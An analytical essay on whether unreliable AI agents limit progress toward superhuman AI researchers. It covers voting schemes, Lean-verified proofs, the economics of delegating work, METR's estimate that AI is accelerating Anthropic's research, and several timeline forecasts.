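Voting needs no separate checker. Several copies of a model answer the same question, and the system treats agreement as a sign that the answer is right. Meyerson and colleagues tested the limits of this method with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, the shortest solution takes 2^D − 1 moves. Leading reasoning models had usually managed five or six disks, or up to 63 moves, and failed almost completely beyond that. The researchers chose 20 disks, which takes at least 1,048,575 moves.

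Their system, MAKER, made a separate call for every move to gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that does not reason at length before answering. Each prompt contained a strategy for the puzzle, the current arrangement of the disks and the previous move, and the model had to return the next move and the resulting arrangement. MAKER collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other, then passed the winning arrangement to the next call. It threw away any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because these were signs that the model had become confused.

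If p is the chance that one answer is right, d is the required lead and all the wrong votes go to a single alternative, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^d)

The model made roughly one error in 1,000 moves. Without voting, it would have had a 50% chance of completing the first 693 moves without an error. Requiring a two-vote lead cuts the error rate to about one in a million, but the chance of finishing the whole puzzle without an error is still only 35%. With a three-vote lead, the error rate is about one in a billion and that chance rises to 99.9%.

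In the actual run, MAKER completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

The cost of this method grows only a little faster than the number of steps, because the required vote lead grows with the logarithm of that number. But the steps have to be small, because votes help only when they match, and long sequences of moves rarely match exactly. For a model that gets 99% of moves right, giving each call 1,000 moves instead of one would multiply the cost by more than 10,000.

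The errors also have to be largely independent. When Meyerson and colleagues had the model answer the same 10,000 sampled moves twice, it got no move wrong both times. But in the full run, a few moves had much higher error rates for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Discarding answers that showed signs of confusion helped most with these moves. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time.

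The puzzle suited the method unusually well. The prompt contained a complete strategy, so every move had one right answer. A short description of the disks replaced the history of the task, and software could compare two answers exactly. The moves also stayed about equally hard as the puzzle grew. The researchers accept that a short computer program can solve the puzzle without errors. They wanted to test how reliably models carry out a plan, which they distinguish from having the insight to make one.

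Real projects often lack these properties. If a model is more likely to choose a particular wrong answer than the right one, voting makes it less accurate. For example, if a model chooses the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60%, requiring a lead of three votes lowers its accuracy to 23%.

Dividing a task also doesn't make it more reliable unless someone or something checks the pieces. On the Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6, an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours completes an 80-hour task 35% of the time. If the firm splits the task into eight ten-hour pieces, each succeeds 74% of the time, but all eight succeed only 9% of the time, because every piece starts with the high failure rate of a fresh task. If a checker catches each failure before the next piece begins, and retries are independent, each piece takes about 1.35 attempts on average. The agent then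 does about 108 hours of work, compared with 229 if it repeats the whole task until it succeeds.

That calculation assumes that a ten-hour piece is no easier than any other ten-hour task. Dividing the work could help more than it suggests if long inputs make each step harder, as they did in Zhao's arithmetic experiments. But each new piece has to start from a correct intermediate result, which voting supplied in the Towers of Hanoi.

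Meyerson and colleagues have begun to let agents decide how to divide the work. Some agents propose ways to split a problem, others vote on the proposals, and others solve the pieces. The results on multiplying large numbers were promising, but the researchers leave open whether some important problems are impossible to divide or too hard to divide well.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics comes closest to having a perfect checker. Lean, a software proof assistant, verifies every logical step of a proof written in its formal language. SiliconANGLE (2026), reporting on an earlier set of OpenAI's results, explained that Lean either accepts or rejects a proof, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, but that is usually far less work than checking the proof.

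This combination has produced results that the best human experts had failed to reach. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large collection of results from an internal model, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), the conjecture says roughly that satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard, even if a poor approximation is acceptable. The proof and some of the other results came with Lean certificates.

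Later that month, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture in every dimension. The conjecture, which dates from 1991, is that waves can focus to an extreme degree only briefly. It implies two other famous conjectures, Kakeya's and Stein's. *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现* (张, 2026) reports that the model produced the proof on 18 October and that a Lean version was ready the next day.

A good checker matters even more when a result surprises the experts. Two days before the local smoothing proof, an OpenAI model disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long computers need to solve certain logical puzzles. Most researchers had believed it, and hundreds of papers depended on it. Lean verified the disproof within a day. Without such a check, an unreliable agent's claim to have overturned a widely held conjecture would normally deserve little attention.

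This kind of work needs only one successful attempt. When Lean rather than a person identifies the correct attempt, the agent and the checker together can count as superhuman, at least for that kind of problem. After an OpenAI model disproved a geometry conjecture in May, OpenAI measured how often its models succeeded on the problem with different amounts of computing power. That success rate affects how much such a result costs, but not whether the proof is correct.

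Running many agents helped in at least one case. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the motion of fluids, in September by running about 10,000 agents at a cost of "millions of dollars". If 10,000 agents worked independently and each had only a one-in-2,000 chance of success, at least one would succeed more than 99% of the time. But so many agents are not always necessary. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results released on 6 October came from a single prompt to a single agent. A single agent can also try and abandon many approaches within one run.

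The number of successes doesn't show how reliable the model is, because reliability also depends on how many problems it attempted and failed. This hardly matters for the argument about timelines, since these proofs refute the general claim that agents must become reliable on single runs before they can outperform the best people at anything important.

### Work without a cheap checker

The Unique Games paper illustrates the limits of this approach. Lean could verify the paper's logic, which was correct, but no software checked whether the explanation made sense to a reader. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years. She found the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help", with citations that were often irrelevant. A day after the release, humans appeared to have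 understood almost none of the new proofs.

OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the October manuscripts as "a form of raw research data", which outside experts would help turn into understanding. People had also chosen the famous questions in advance. Aaronson thinks everyone who cared about solving crisply stated problems is now in the same position as his wife, Moshkovitz. She can still imagine a good future for mathematicians who have creative ideas that AI could help check. Neither remark proves that AI can't choose good questions, but a proof assistant can't test that ability.

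In the month when OpenAI's models settled these conjectures, its agents completed only 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks delegated to them in other research without help. The comparison isn't exact, because OpenAI used an internal model for the mathematics and its researchers may have used other models for their daily work. It still suggests that impressive results in mathematics are weak evidence that agents can do a few hours of ordinary research alone.

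Most work is harder to check than a formal proof but easier to check than a matter of taste. Software tests catch many errors but cover only some of what a program might do. Experiments can settle a scientific question, but they may take months, which rules out thousands of retries. Reviewing a research plan or a business strategy may require nearly as much judgement as producing it, so the reviewer could often have done the work.

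Checking such work can still help, since recognising a mistake is often easier than avoiding it. Wang and colleagues judged that three safeguards together could have addressed most of the errors in their sample of failed runs: independent reviewers who read the evidence that agents had ignored, task requirements fixed at the start, and regular checks of beliefs against the outside world. But they based this judgement on records of the failed runs and didn't rerun the agents with the safeguards. They also can't say how often a reviewer would raise a false alarm.

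Restoring the agent to an earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. Restoring an agent can also erase its memory of an action without undoing the action. Wang and colleagues cite agent frameworks in which a restored agent can repeat a payment that has already gone through. An agent can safely retry a failed proof because the failure changes nothing, but it can't restart a failed negotiation with a supplier from scratch.

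More work may become checkable as people build simulations, write precise specifications and train AI reviewers. What happened in mathematics would then extend to other fields, even if single runs became no more reliable. For now, the strongest evidence comes from work that takes almost no effort to check, but agentic superintelligence has to cover virtually all tasks.

### When delegation pays

Where checking costs something, an agent's success rate determines whether using it is worthwhile. Suppose a person has to redo any task that the agent fails. Delegation then costs the attempt, the review and, with probability 1 − p, the person's full time on the task. It is cheaper than giving the task to the person straight away if

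attempt + review < p × human cost

For a three-hour task with a 46% success rate, the limit is about 83 minutes of a person's time for the attempt and review together. An agent that fails more often than it succeeds can therefore still be worth using, as long as someone can tell fairly quickly whether it succeeded.

If the reviewer misses one failure in ten, and each missed failure later takes ten hours to fix, the limit falls from 83 minutes to 60. If each takes 30 hours to fix, delegation loses money even when the attempt and the review are free. This is one reason a success rate good enough for drafting an internal report can be too low for changing a bank's payment system.

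Each failure also makes another attempt less valuable. Suppose a set of three-hour tasks has the same mix as in the GPT-5 example, so that a first attempt succeeds half the time. The firm should then be willing to spend up to 90 minutes on the first attempt and its review. If that attempt fails, the task is more likely to be one the agent never solves. A second attempt has only a 17% chance of success, so the limit drops to 30 minutes, and after a second failure it drops to 18 minutes. Several retries make sense if software can test the result in a minute, but a person who needs 40 minutes to review each attempt should stop after one failure.

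### Whether long agent runs cost too much

Repeated attempts may also be becoming too expensive. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord used a METR chart to estimate what agents cost per hour of the human work they replace. At the task lengths where they were cheapest, the agents cost between 40 cents and $40 an hour, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. They cost far more near the limits of their ability. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half.

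On those figures, a firm would lose money using GPT-5 for two-hour tasks. An attempt costs $240, as much as the engineer's work, but with a success rate of about 50% the firm should pay no more than $120. On 45-minute tasks, an attempt costs about $10 and, on METR's curve, succeeds about 70% of the time. The firm could then spend more than $50, or nearly half an hour of an engineer's time, on the review without losing money.

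Ord found moderate evidence that hourly costs rise exponentially as horizons grow. If so, some of METR's trend comes from spending that customers could not sustain, and practical use will fall further behind the trend over time. He acknowledged that the chart covered few models and that it priced OpenAI's newer models using estimates based on o1, an expensive older one.

Ord's method probably also exaggerates the costs. It divides the spending limit at which an agent reached a given horizon by the length of that horizon. The limit has to be high enough to allow successes on much longer tasks, which raise the measured horizon, so it is a poor guide to the cost of a typical task. In METR's published runs, GPT-5's successful attempts at one-to-two-hour tasks had a median cost of $1.29. Across leading models, successes near the 50% horizon cost roughly 3% of what a person would, and that share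 has not risen as horizons have grown. These figures may understate agents' costs, because agents may succeed mainly on tasks that happen to be cheap, but they would have to be wrong by a large factor for computing costs to be the main obstacle.

Human review is then the larger expense, and it doesn't get cheaper as computing does. A cost model posted on a forum in February 2026 predicts slow progress on long tasks for this reason, with agents reaching a 50% chance of completing month-long plans only around January 2029. That date assumes a 50% horizon of five hours in February 2026 that doubles every seven months, reaching 160 hours, or about one working month, after five doublings. The shape of the failure curve, which is central to the rest of the model, doesn't affect this date.

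Both inputs were too pessimistic for METR's tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours that same month. The forum model projected 40 hours for November 2027, but the best agents reached about that a year earlier. At the recent pace, agents would have even odds of completing month-long tasks in mid-2027. Real assignments are harder. The gap of 11 to 18 times between benchmarks and OpenAI's own work adds 12 to 15 months, which moves the date to the second half of 2028. The forum model's date could therefore turn out nearly right for real work, even though its inputs were wrong for the benchmark.

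Delegation can also be worthwhile at success rates below 50%. If an attempt costs 3% of what a person would be paid to do the task, and reviewing it takes a fifth of the time the person would need, delegation breaks even at a success rate of 23%. An agent with a 40-hour horizon should complete month-long benchmark tasks 24% of the time on METR's curve with a slope of 0.8, and 20% on the Weibull curve. So delegating a month of checkable software work was already close to breaking even in November 2026. This assumes that a reviewer can spot a failed month-long project in about four days, which seems plausible for software with good tests but doubtful for research whose value may take years to become clear.

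High costs would probably delay the wide use of agents more than they would delay the first superhuman agents. A business has no reason to spend more on an agent than on the person it replaces, but an AI company may spend far more for a capability that nobody else has, as OpenAI did when it spent more on the Navier–Stokes problem than the $1 million prize for solving it.

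## Whether unreliable agents can still speed up AI research

An agent that fails half of its long assignments can still save its supervisor time. If the supervisor is an AI researcher, some of the time saved goes into building the next agent, which should fail less often. Unreliable agents could therefore help produce reliable ones, and no agent would have to work unsupervised until late in the process. This is the main reason to think that reliability limits need not delay superintelligence by much.

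In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier risk report by Anthropic and objected that the company had overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before automating it fully. By November, METR had evidence, most of it secret, that this acceleration was happening.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said that 1.3 times or 3 times the old rate would not have surprised it. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the team was not unanimous even about that.

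According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks on the work, with staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They saw scores for unreleased models but did not try those models.

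The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well. Including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. One possible reason is that the scores of Anthropic's older models were too low, which would make the later growth look faster than it was.

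So the public numbers alone are compatible with almost no acceleration. METR's confidence in a doubling comes largely from evidence that Anthropic redacted, including intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic improvement, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR says the redacted material was a majority of the evidence it found most informative. Anthropic withheld it on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster.

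Readers therefore have to decide how far to trust METR. It took no payment and controlled its own conclusions, though it did accept free use of Anthropic's models. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of two. The private version of the same report put the central estimate just under two, which the company thought more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a similar figure, 1.97, from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

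AI's share of the acceleration is harder to estimate. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, with substantial uncertainty. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and thought factors other than AI probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus.

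The staff mostly described supervised help. One researcher said that coding up an idea used to take a day or two, so the staff skipped some experiments. With AI, they test many more. METR judged that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers reported "signs of life". If METR is right, AI nearly doubled the pace of progress at one company before it could do the central work unsupervised.

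### How much faster researchers would have to work

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers, and Cotra (2026) works out how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and saw only its public version.

Progress in AI comes from more training compute and from better algorithms. If total progress is to double while compute keeps growing at its old rate, the whole increase has to come from algorithms. If algorithms normally account for half of progress, they must improve three times as fast, since half of 3 plus half of 1 is 2. If they normally account for two-thirds, they must improve two and a half times as fast.

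Better algorithms in turn require both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so that the rate of discovery is proportional to

√(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute is held fixed, tripling the rate takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty in METR's estimate, she gets four to nine times. She then raises it to roughly ten, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner and each new one takes more work.

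The same arithmetic fits a more modest estimate. *My picture of the present in AI* puts the speed-up at 1.6x for engineering and only about 1.15x for overall AI progress. Taking the square root of 1.6 gives a 1.26x speed-up in algorithmic progress. If algorithms account for half to two-thirds of AI progress, the overall speed-up is 1.13x to 1.18x.

Cotra finds it striking that Anthropic's staff say their best internal model makes them about 12 times faster, close to the tenfold speed-up her model requires. This is weak support because the figure comes from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. In its May review, METR had already complained about how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Brinsa instead sees a warning that people can feel 12 times as productive while the company's models improve only twice as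 fast. Both readings are possible, because Cotra's model predicts roughly this combination, but it could also arise if the staff were exaggerating and something else had caused the doubling.

In her model, discoveries keep getting harder, so the speed-up from AI has to keep growing just to hold progress at its new pace. If agents stopped improving, the extra progress would fade. The argument that unreliable agents can produce reliable ones therefore depends on each generation being noticeably more useful than the last, though not necessarily able to work alone.

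### The November forecasts

Five days after METR's assessment, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts sharply earlier. Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's estimates that AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, close to the 1.74 (2^0.8) that 80% of a doubling gives on a logarithmic scale. That speedup would be five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, even though most of the scenario's other measurable predictions have come true later than predicted.

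In August, even the most aggressive version of the group's model, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. Ryan Greenblatt was also surprised, having expected a speed-up of 1.15x to 1.3x this year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. Mowshowitz was not surprised, partly because Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5x or more six weeks earlier, in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5.

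Lifland and colleagues then estimated the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways.

| Method | Date | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line growth in research taste | July or September 2027 | Progress keeps its recent pace, with no further speed-up from automation |
| Growth in the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 | The reports are accurate and the growth stays exponential |
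| Anthropic's data on how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 | The shares keep changing as they have so far |
| Speed-up of software research per point on the Epoch index | December 2027 | The staff reports are accurate |
| The same method | July 2027 | All the speed-up came in the past 12 months |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | Some time in 2027 | Better software alone can sustain accelerating progress |
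| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7x speed-up in November | February 2027 | The model is sound although it thought 1.7x unlikely |

All the forecasters in the group now think the Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, previously gave it even odds of arriving by the end of 2028. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65% chance that TED-AI, which could do all white-collar work, arrives before 2028.

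The agreement between the methods is less impressive than it looks, because most of them draw on Anthropic's data in some form and an error there would move several dates at once. The group names METR's assessment as its single biggest reason for the change. The last row deserves particular caution because the model had given less than a 4% chance to an event that then happened. Lifland and colleagues kept the few simulations that got it right. They also looked into whether the model was wrong, but reached no strong conclusion about what the problem was. When they also required the simulations to show a speed-up of only 1.2x in May, the date moved later.

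The 1.7 figure is also uncertain. If the true acceleration is 1.3x, the low end of what would not surprise METR, and AI accounts for 80% of it, then AI's contribution is about 1.23x. That is within the range Greenblatt expected, so much of the case for moving the forecasts would disappear. If the true acceleration is 3x, the same 80% share would put AI's contribution at 2.4x.

The group's forecast also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, but some AI company leaders have called for one. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies to slow the pace at which they improve their models (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). A few days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist had called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).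 Lifland and colleagues themselves want a pause. If companies did slow down and 2027 passed without a Superhuman AI Researcher, that would not show whether unreliability had been an obstacle.

OpenAI's schedule is somewhat later and sets a lower bar. In September, the company said it was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. Other observers moved in the same direction as the AI Futures Project, though not all as far. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that many sceptics remain.

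### Work that agents cannot take over

The main objection is that speeding up part of a job helps only as far as the rest allows. If a share f of the work runs s times faster and the remainder runs at its old speed, the whole runs faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

Under Amdahl's law, the work that agents don't speed up limits how much faster AI research can go overall. If agents do tasks that take up 80% of research time ten times faster, research as a whole goes 1 / (0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6, times faster. Even if agents did those tasks instantly, it would go only five times faster.

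| Share of the work that AI speeds up | That share runs 3 times faster | 10 times faster | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 2.7 | 6.9 | 20 |

Amdahl's law assumes that every kind of work is needed in fixed amounts. In Cotra's square-root model, enough extra labour can always make up for scarce computing power. A hundredfold increase in labour would make discovery ten times faster in her model, whereas Amdahl's law would limit the speedup however much labour was added. Real research is probably somewhere between the two. Researchers can use extra labour to design smaller experiments or abandon bad ones early, but eventually they have to train a large model to find out whether an idea works at scale.

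Ordinary software development shows how strong such limits can be. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026). Downloads did not rise to match either. If the 180% increase means coding is 2.8 times faster, Amdahl's law gives a 30% gain when coding is about 36% of the work behind a release. Arvind Narayanan similarly estimated that writing and debugging code was about a third of a software engineer's job. The match is rough because 180% is the top of a range and more activity is not the same as faster work.

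Human review is an obvious candidate for the part that doesn't speed up. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic describes delegating a growing share of its AI development to AI. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the real gain. According to 智东西's *即将IPO的大模型巨头，劝你暂停AI研究* (2026), the company expects human work to narrow towards reviewing code, and people to become the bottleneck once they can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

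One large firm seems not to have reached that point. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers whose employer had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share later reverted did not rise. But developers revert changes only as a last resort, and a poor design can stay in a program for years.

Computing power is a harder limit, because a company can't get more of it by hiring people or prompting agents. An experiment that now takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a free cluster. Agents also use computing power. Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers spend as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents. A company short of chips may have to choose between running more agents and running more of the experiments they propose.

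Judgement may be the hardest part of research to delegate. Anthropic thinks people are still better at choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and giving up on dead ends. It also argues that most progress comes from the tedious work of scaling, testing and fixing, which AI does best. In one AI safety project, agents that designed and ran all their own experiments closed 97% of a measured performance gap, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. People may not keep their edge in judgement for long either, since in records of real research, Anthropic's models picked a better next step than people did 64% of the time. But picking the next step is a smaller decision than choosing what a laboratory should work on for the next year, and nobody has published a similar comparison for that.

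METR's assessment answers part of this objection. Lines of code are an input, and a company can multiply them without getting better models. Index scores measure the finished models, so they already reflect the effects of review, queues for computing power and bad decisions. If those scores really are rising twice as fast because of AI, the bottlenecks have not cancelled the gain so far. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That finding is among the hardest to check because, as Mowshowitz notes, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of agent use because of such bottlenecks.

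### Fast progress with agents that often fail

Naam doubts that superintelligence is imminent, because agents do much worse on AI companies' own work than on benchmarks. If agents inside OpenAI and Google are reliable only for tasks of about ten minutes, they seem unlikely to redesign themselves soon. He does not dismiss METR's finding that AI is accelerating progress at Anthropic, but he calls the company's secrecy about the evidence irresponsible.

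Whether this refutes the forecasts depends on how much a researcher can gain from an agent that usually needs help. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of delegated two-to-four-hour tasks without help. Suppose one of these tasks would take a researcher three hours, and briefing the agent and checking its work takes 15 minutes.

If the researcher redoes every failed task from scratch, each task takes 112 minutes on average, making the researcher 1.6 times as fast. Many failures don't need a full redo. If half an hour of help rescues another 30% of the tasks and the researcher redoes only the remaining 24%, the average falls to 67 minutes, and the researcher is 2.7 times as fast. If the researcher can drop the tasks the agent fails, each finished task takes 33 minutes, and the researcher is 5.5 times as fast.

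So agents that fail often can still usefully speed up research. A tenfold speed-up, which Cotra thinks a doubling of progress may require, would be much harder to achieve at these success rates. It allows an average of 18 minutes per three-hour task. Briefing and checking take 15 of those, and the remaining three are enough to redo fewer than 2% of the tasks. A researcher who abandoned the failed tasks instead could spend only about eight minutes on each attempt.

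Abandoning the tasks that agents fail at is more reasonable in research than in most jobs. Someone with ten ideas and time to test two still gains if agents can test only five. The researcher who told METR about the skipped experiments was describing this kind of gain. But the ideas an agent can't implement may be the most original ones. A company also still needs the software that runs its models when an agent fails to write it, and OpenAI's agents succeeded at that kind of work unassisted only a quarter of the time.

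There are other ways to reconcile the numbers. OpenAI's two bands leave out tasks under two hours, which may fill much of a researcher's day and on which agents fail less. Anthropic's agents may also be better than OpenAI's at real work. The labour speed-up may well be far below ten, and METR's central estimate, or AI's share of it, too high. The low end of METR's range would require a much smaller labour speed-up. If AI's contribution is 1.23x, then on Cotra's assumptions, before she allows for discoveries getting harder, researchers would need to be only about 1.8 to 2.1 times as fast. Even agents with OpenAI's success rates could plausibly provide that.

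Naam's figures are therefore good evidence that agents can't yet run AI research by themselves, and some evidence against the largest claims of acceleration. They don't show that self-improvement will be slow. Even a 1.5x acceleration, if it lasted, would bring the next two years of progress eight months sooner, and OpenAI's unassisted success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks has doubled since March.

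His argument is stronger against the final step. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how far gains on these carry over to broader work. Models could keep improving twice as fast on everything a computer can score while their judgement improved at its old pace. Research would then speed up only until the work that needs people limited it. If people still had to do a fifth of the work, Amdahl's law would cap the speed-up at fivefold, which would still bring most kinds of progress forward by years. But the Superhuman AI Researcher has to do that last fifth as well, so faster research would bring it forward only if some of that research were about improving agents' judgement.

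## Whether a reliability limit could give way quickly

Agents' reliability could improve slowly for years and then stop being an obstacle within months. If so, slow progress is weak evidence about when superhuman agents will arrive. Time horizons, the lengths of tasks that agents can complete at a given success rate, may grow faster than exponentially, so that the last doublings take almost no time. Requiring a fixed success rate may also be a mistake, because people fail at long tasks too. If agents' other abilities keep growing while unreliability limits them, fixing the unreliability could produce superhuman agents almost at once.

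### Growth faster than exponential

An agent that makes one error in 100 steps has an even chance of completing 693 steps if it repairs nine errors out of ten, and about 6,900 steps if it repairs 99 out of 100. If it repairs every error, its chance of success no longer depends on the length of the task.

If this skill improves so that the share of errors an agent misses halves every few months, the agent's horizon doubles every few months, which is ordinary exponential growth. The horizon becomes infinite only if the missed share reaches zero by some date. That would be hard to achieve, since some mistakes leave no trace until a project is over, and others can't be undone.

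Forecasters often represent faster growth by making each doubling take 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes D months, all the doublings together take

D × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 10 × D

If the first doubling takes 3.6 months, the horizon becomes unbounded after 36 months. The table starts from a 50% horizon of 40 hours in November 2026.

| Doublings | Horizon | Months if every doubling takes 3.6 | Months if each takes 10% less |
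|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 working months | 18 | 15 |
| 10 | 20 working years | 36 | 23 |
| 20 | 21,000 working years | 72 | 32 |
| 30 | 21 million working years | 108 | 34 |

The first ten doublings take almost two years, and infinitely many more fit into the year after that. The date when the horizon becomes unbounded is very sensitive to how much less time each doubling takes than the last. It is late 2029 at 10% less, late 2032 at 5%, and spring 2028 at 20%. The first five doublings take 16 months at 5% and 15 months at 10%, so these two cases are hard to distinguish using early data.

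*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) used the 10% rule for the *AI 2027* scenario. Lifland gave the rule a 45% chance of describing the trend and Jurkovic 40%, before counting any help from AI with research. Each also gave a 10% chance that every doubling would take longer than the last. Their evidence for the rule was that METR's horizons had doubled every 3.5 months since 2024, compared with every seven months since 2019, though the recent figure came from few models. They also thought that, for people, the step from one-month to two-month tasks is smaller than the step from one-day to two-day tasks. They weren't sure that this applied to AI, which had so far relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning.

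Whether the trend is steady or accelerating matters most when the required horizon is long. Lifland and Jurkovic started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025, doubling every 4.5 months. Lifland's central estimate was that a superhuman coder would need a ten-year horizon on METR's kind of task, which is about 16 doublings away. A steady trend would reach it by spring 2031 and an accelerating one by spring 2028. Jurkovic required a horizon of only a month and a half, which reduces the gap between the two dates from three years to about 15 months.

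*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by a writer called titotal, describes other faults in the model. Fixing the problems that titotal and another critic pointed out moved Lifland's median on this method from August 2027 to November 2029, according to the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*.

The evidence on the growth rule is mixed. In the thread *tdko's Shortform*, one commenter called GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes strong evidence against accelerating growth. Lifland replied that the published graph was simplified and that GPT-5 did not strongly contradict the original model's central accelerating run.

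Results from later models also don't show whether the trend is steady or accelerating. For November 2026, the steady version of the 2025 forecast implies an 80% horizon of 5.4 hours, and the accelerating version implies 12 hours. The best agents' 80% horizon was probably between these, at seven to ten hours.

The doubling time is better evidence against the 10% rule. Under that rule, the doubling time falls by one month every ten months, so a pace of 3.5 months in March 2025 should have become 1.5 months by November 2026. The reported pace was still about 3.6 months. A steady pace fits what METR's David Rein guessed on AXRP in September 2025, with very low confidence, which was that growth had switched to a faster exponential. He also warned that fitting two straight lines to 10 or 15 points is "pretty sketchy".

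Two more posts also favour a plain exponential, though neither is strong evidence. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the speed-up to rapid growth in reinforcement learning and expects a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once that training uses a sizeable fraction of companies' computing power. No slowdown was visible by November. *WeirdML Time Horizons* found that a single curve fitted an independent benchmark remarkably well from June 2023 to February 2026, but had no measured human times to check against.

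A horizon could also rise quickly without any sudden change in the agents. Nguyen and Fithian think that difficulty for AI, which hardly increases between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, could level off again or rise unusually steeply among much longer tasks. If month-long and year-long projects turn out to be about equally hard for agents, an agent that masters the first will soon master the second, but nobody has the tasks to test whether they are.

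### People fail at long tasks too

The AI Futures Project has a more abstract argument for accelerating growth in time horizons. If some AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, it reasons, the trend "must shoot to infinity in finite time". But people's own success rate falls as tasks get longer, and METR's human testers have a finite 50% horizon. An AI could therefore beat people at every length and still have a finite 50% horizon.

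*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* therefore proposes a different measure, the longest task on which an AI model is still more reliable than METR's testers. On METR's curves, this is the length t at which the two success rates cross:

ln t = (β_A × ln h_A − β_P × ln h_P) / (β_A − β_P)

Here h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope, for the agent (A) and for people (P). The human testers' 50% horizon is 98 minutes and GPT-5's is 137 minutes, but the testers' success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer, so they succeed more often than GPT-5 on tasks longer than about 4.5 hours.

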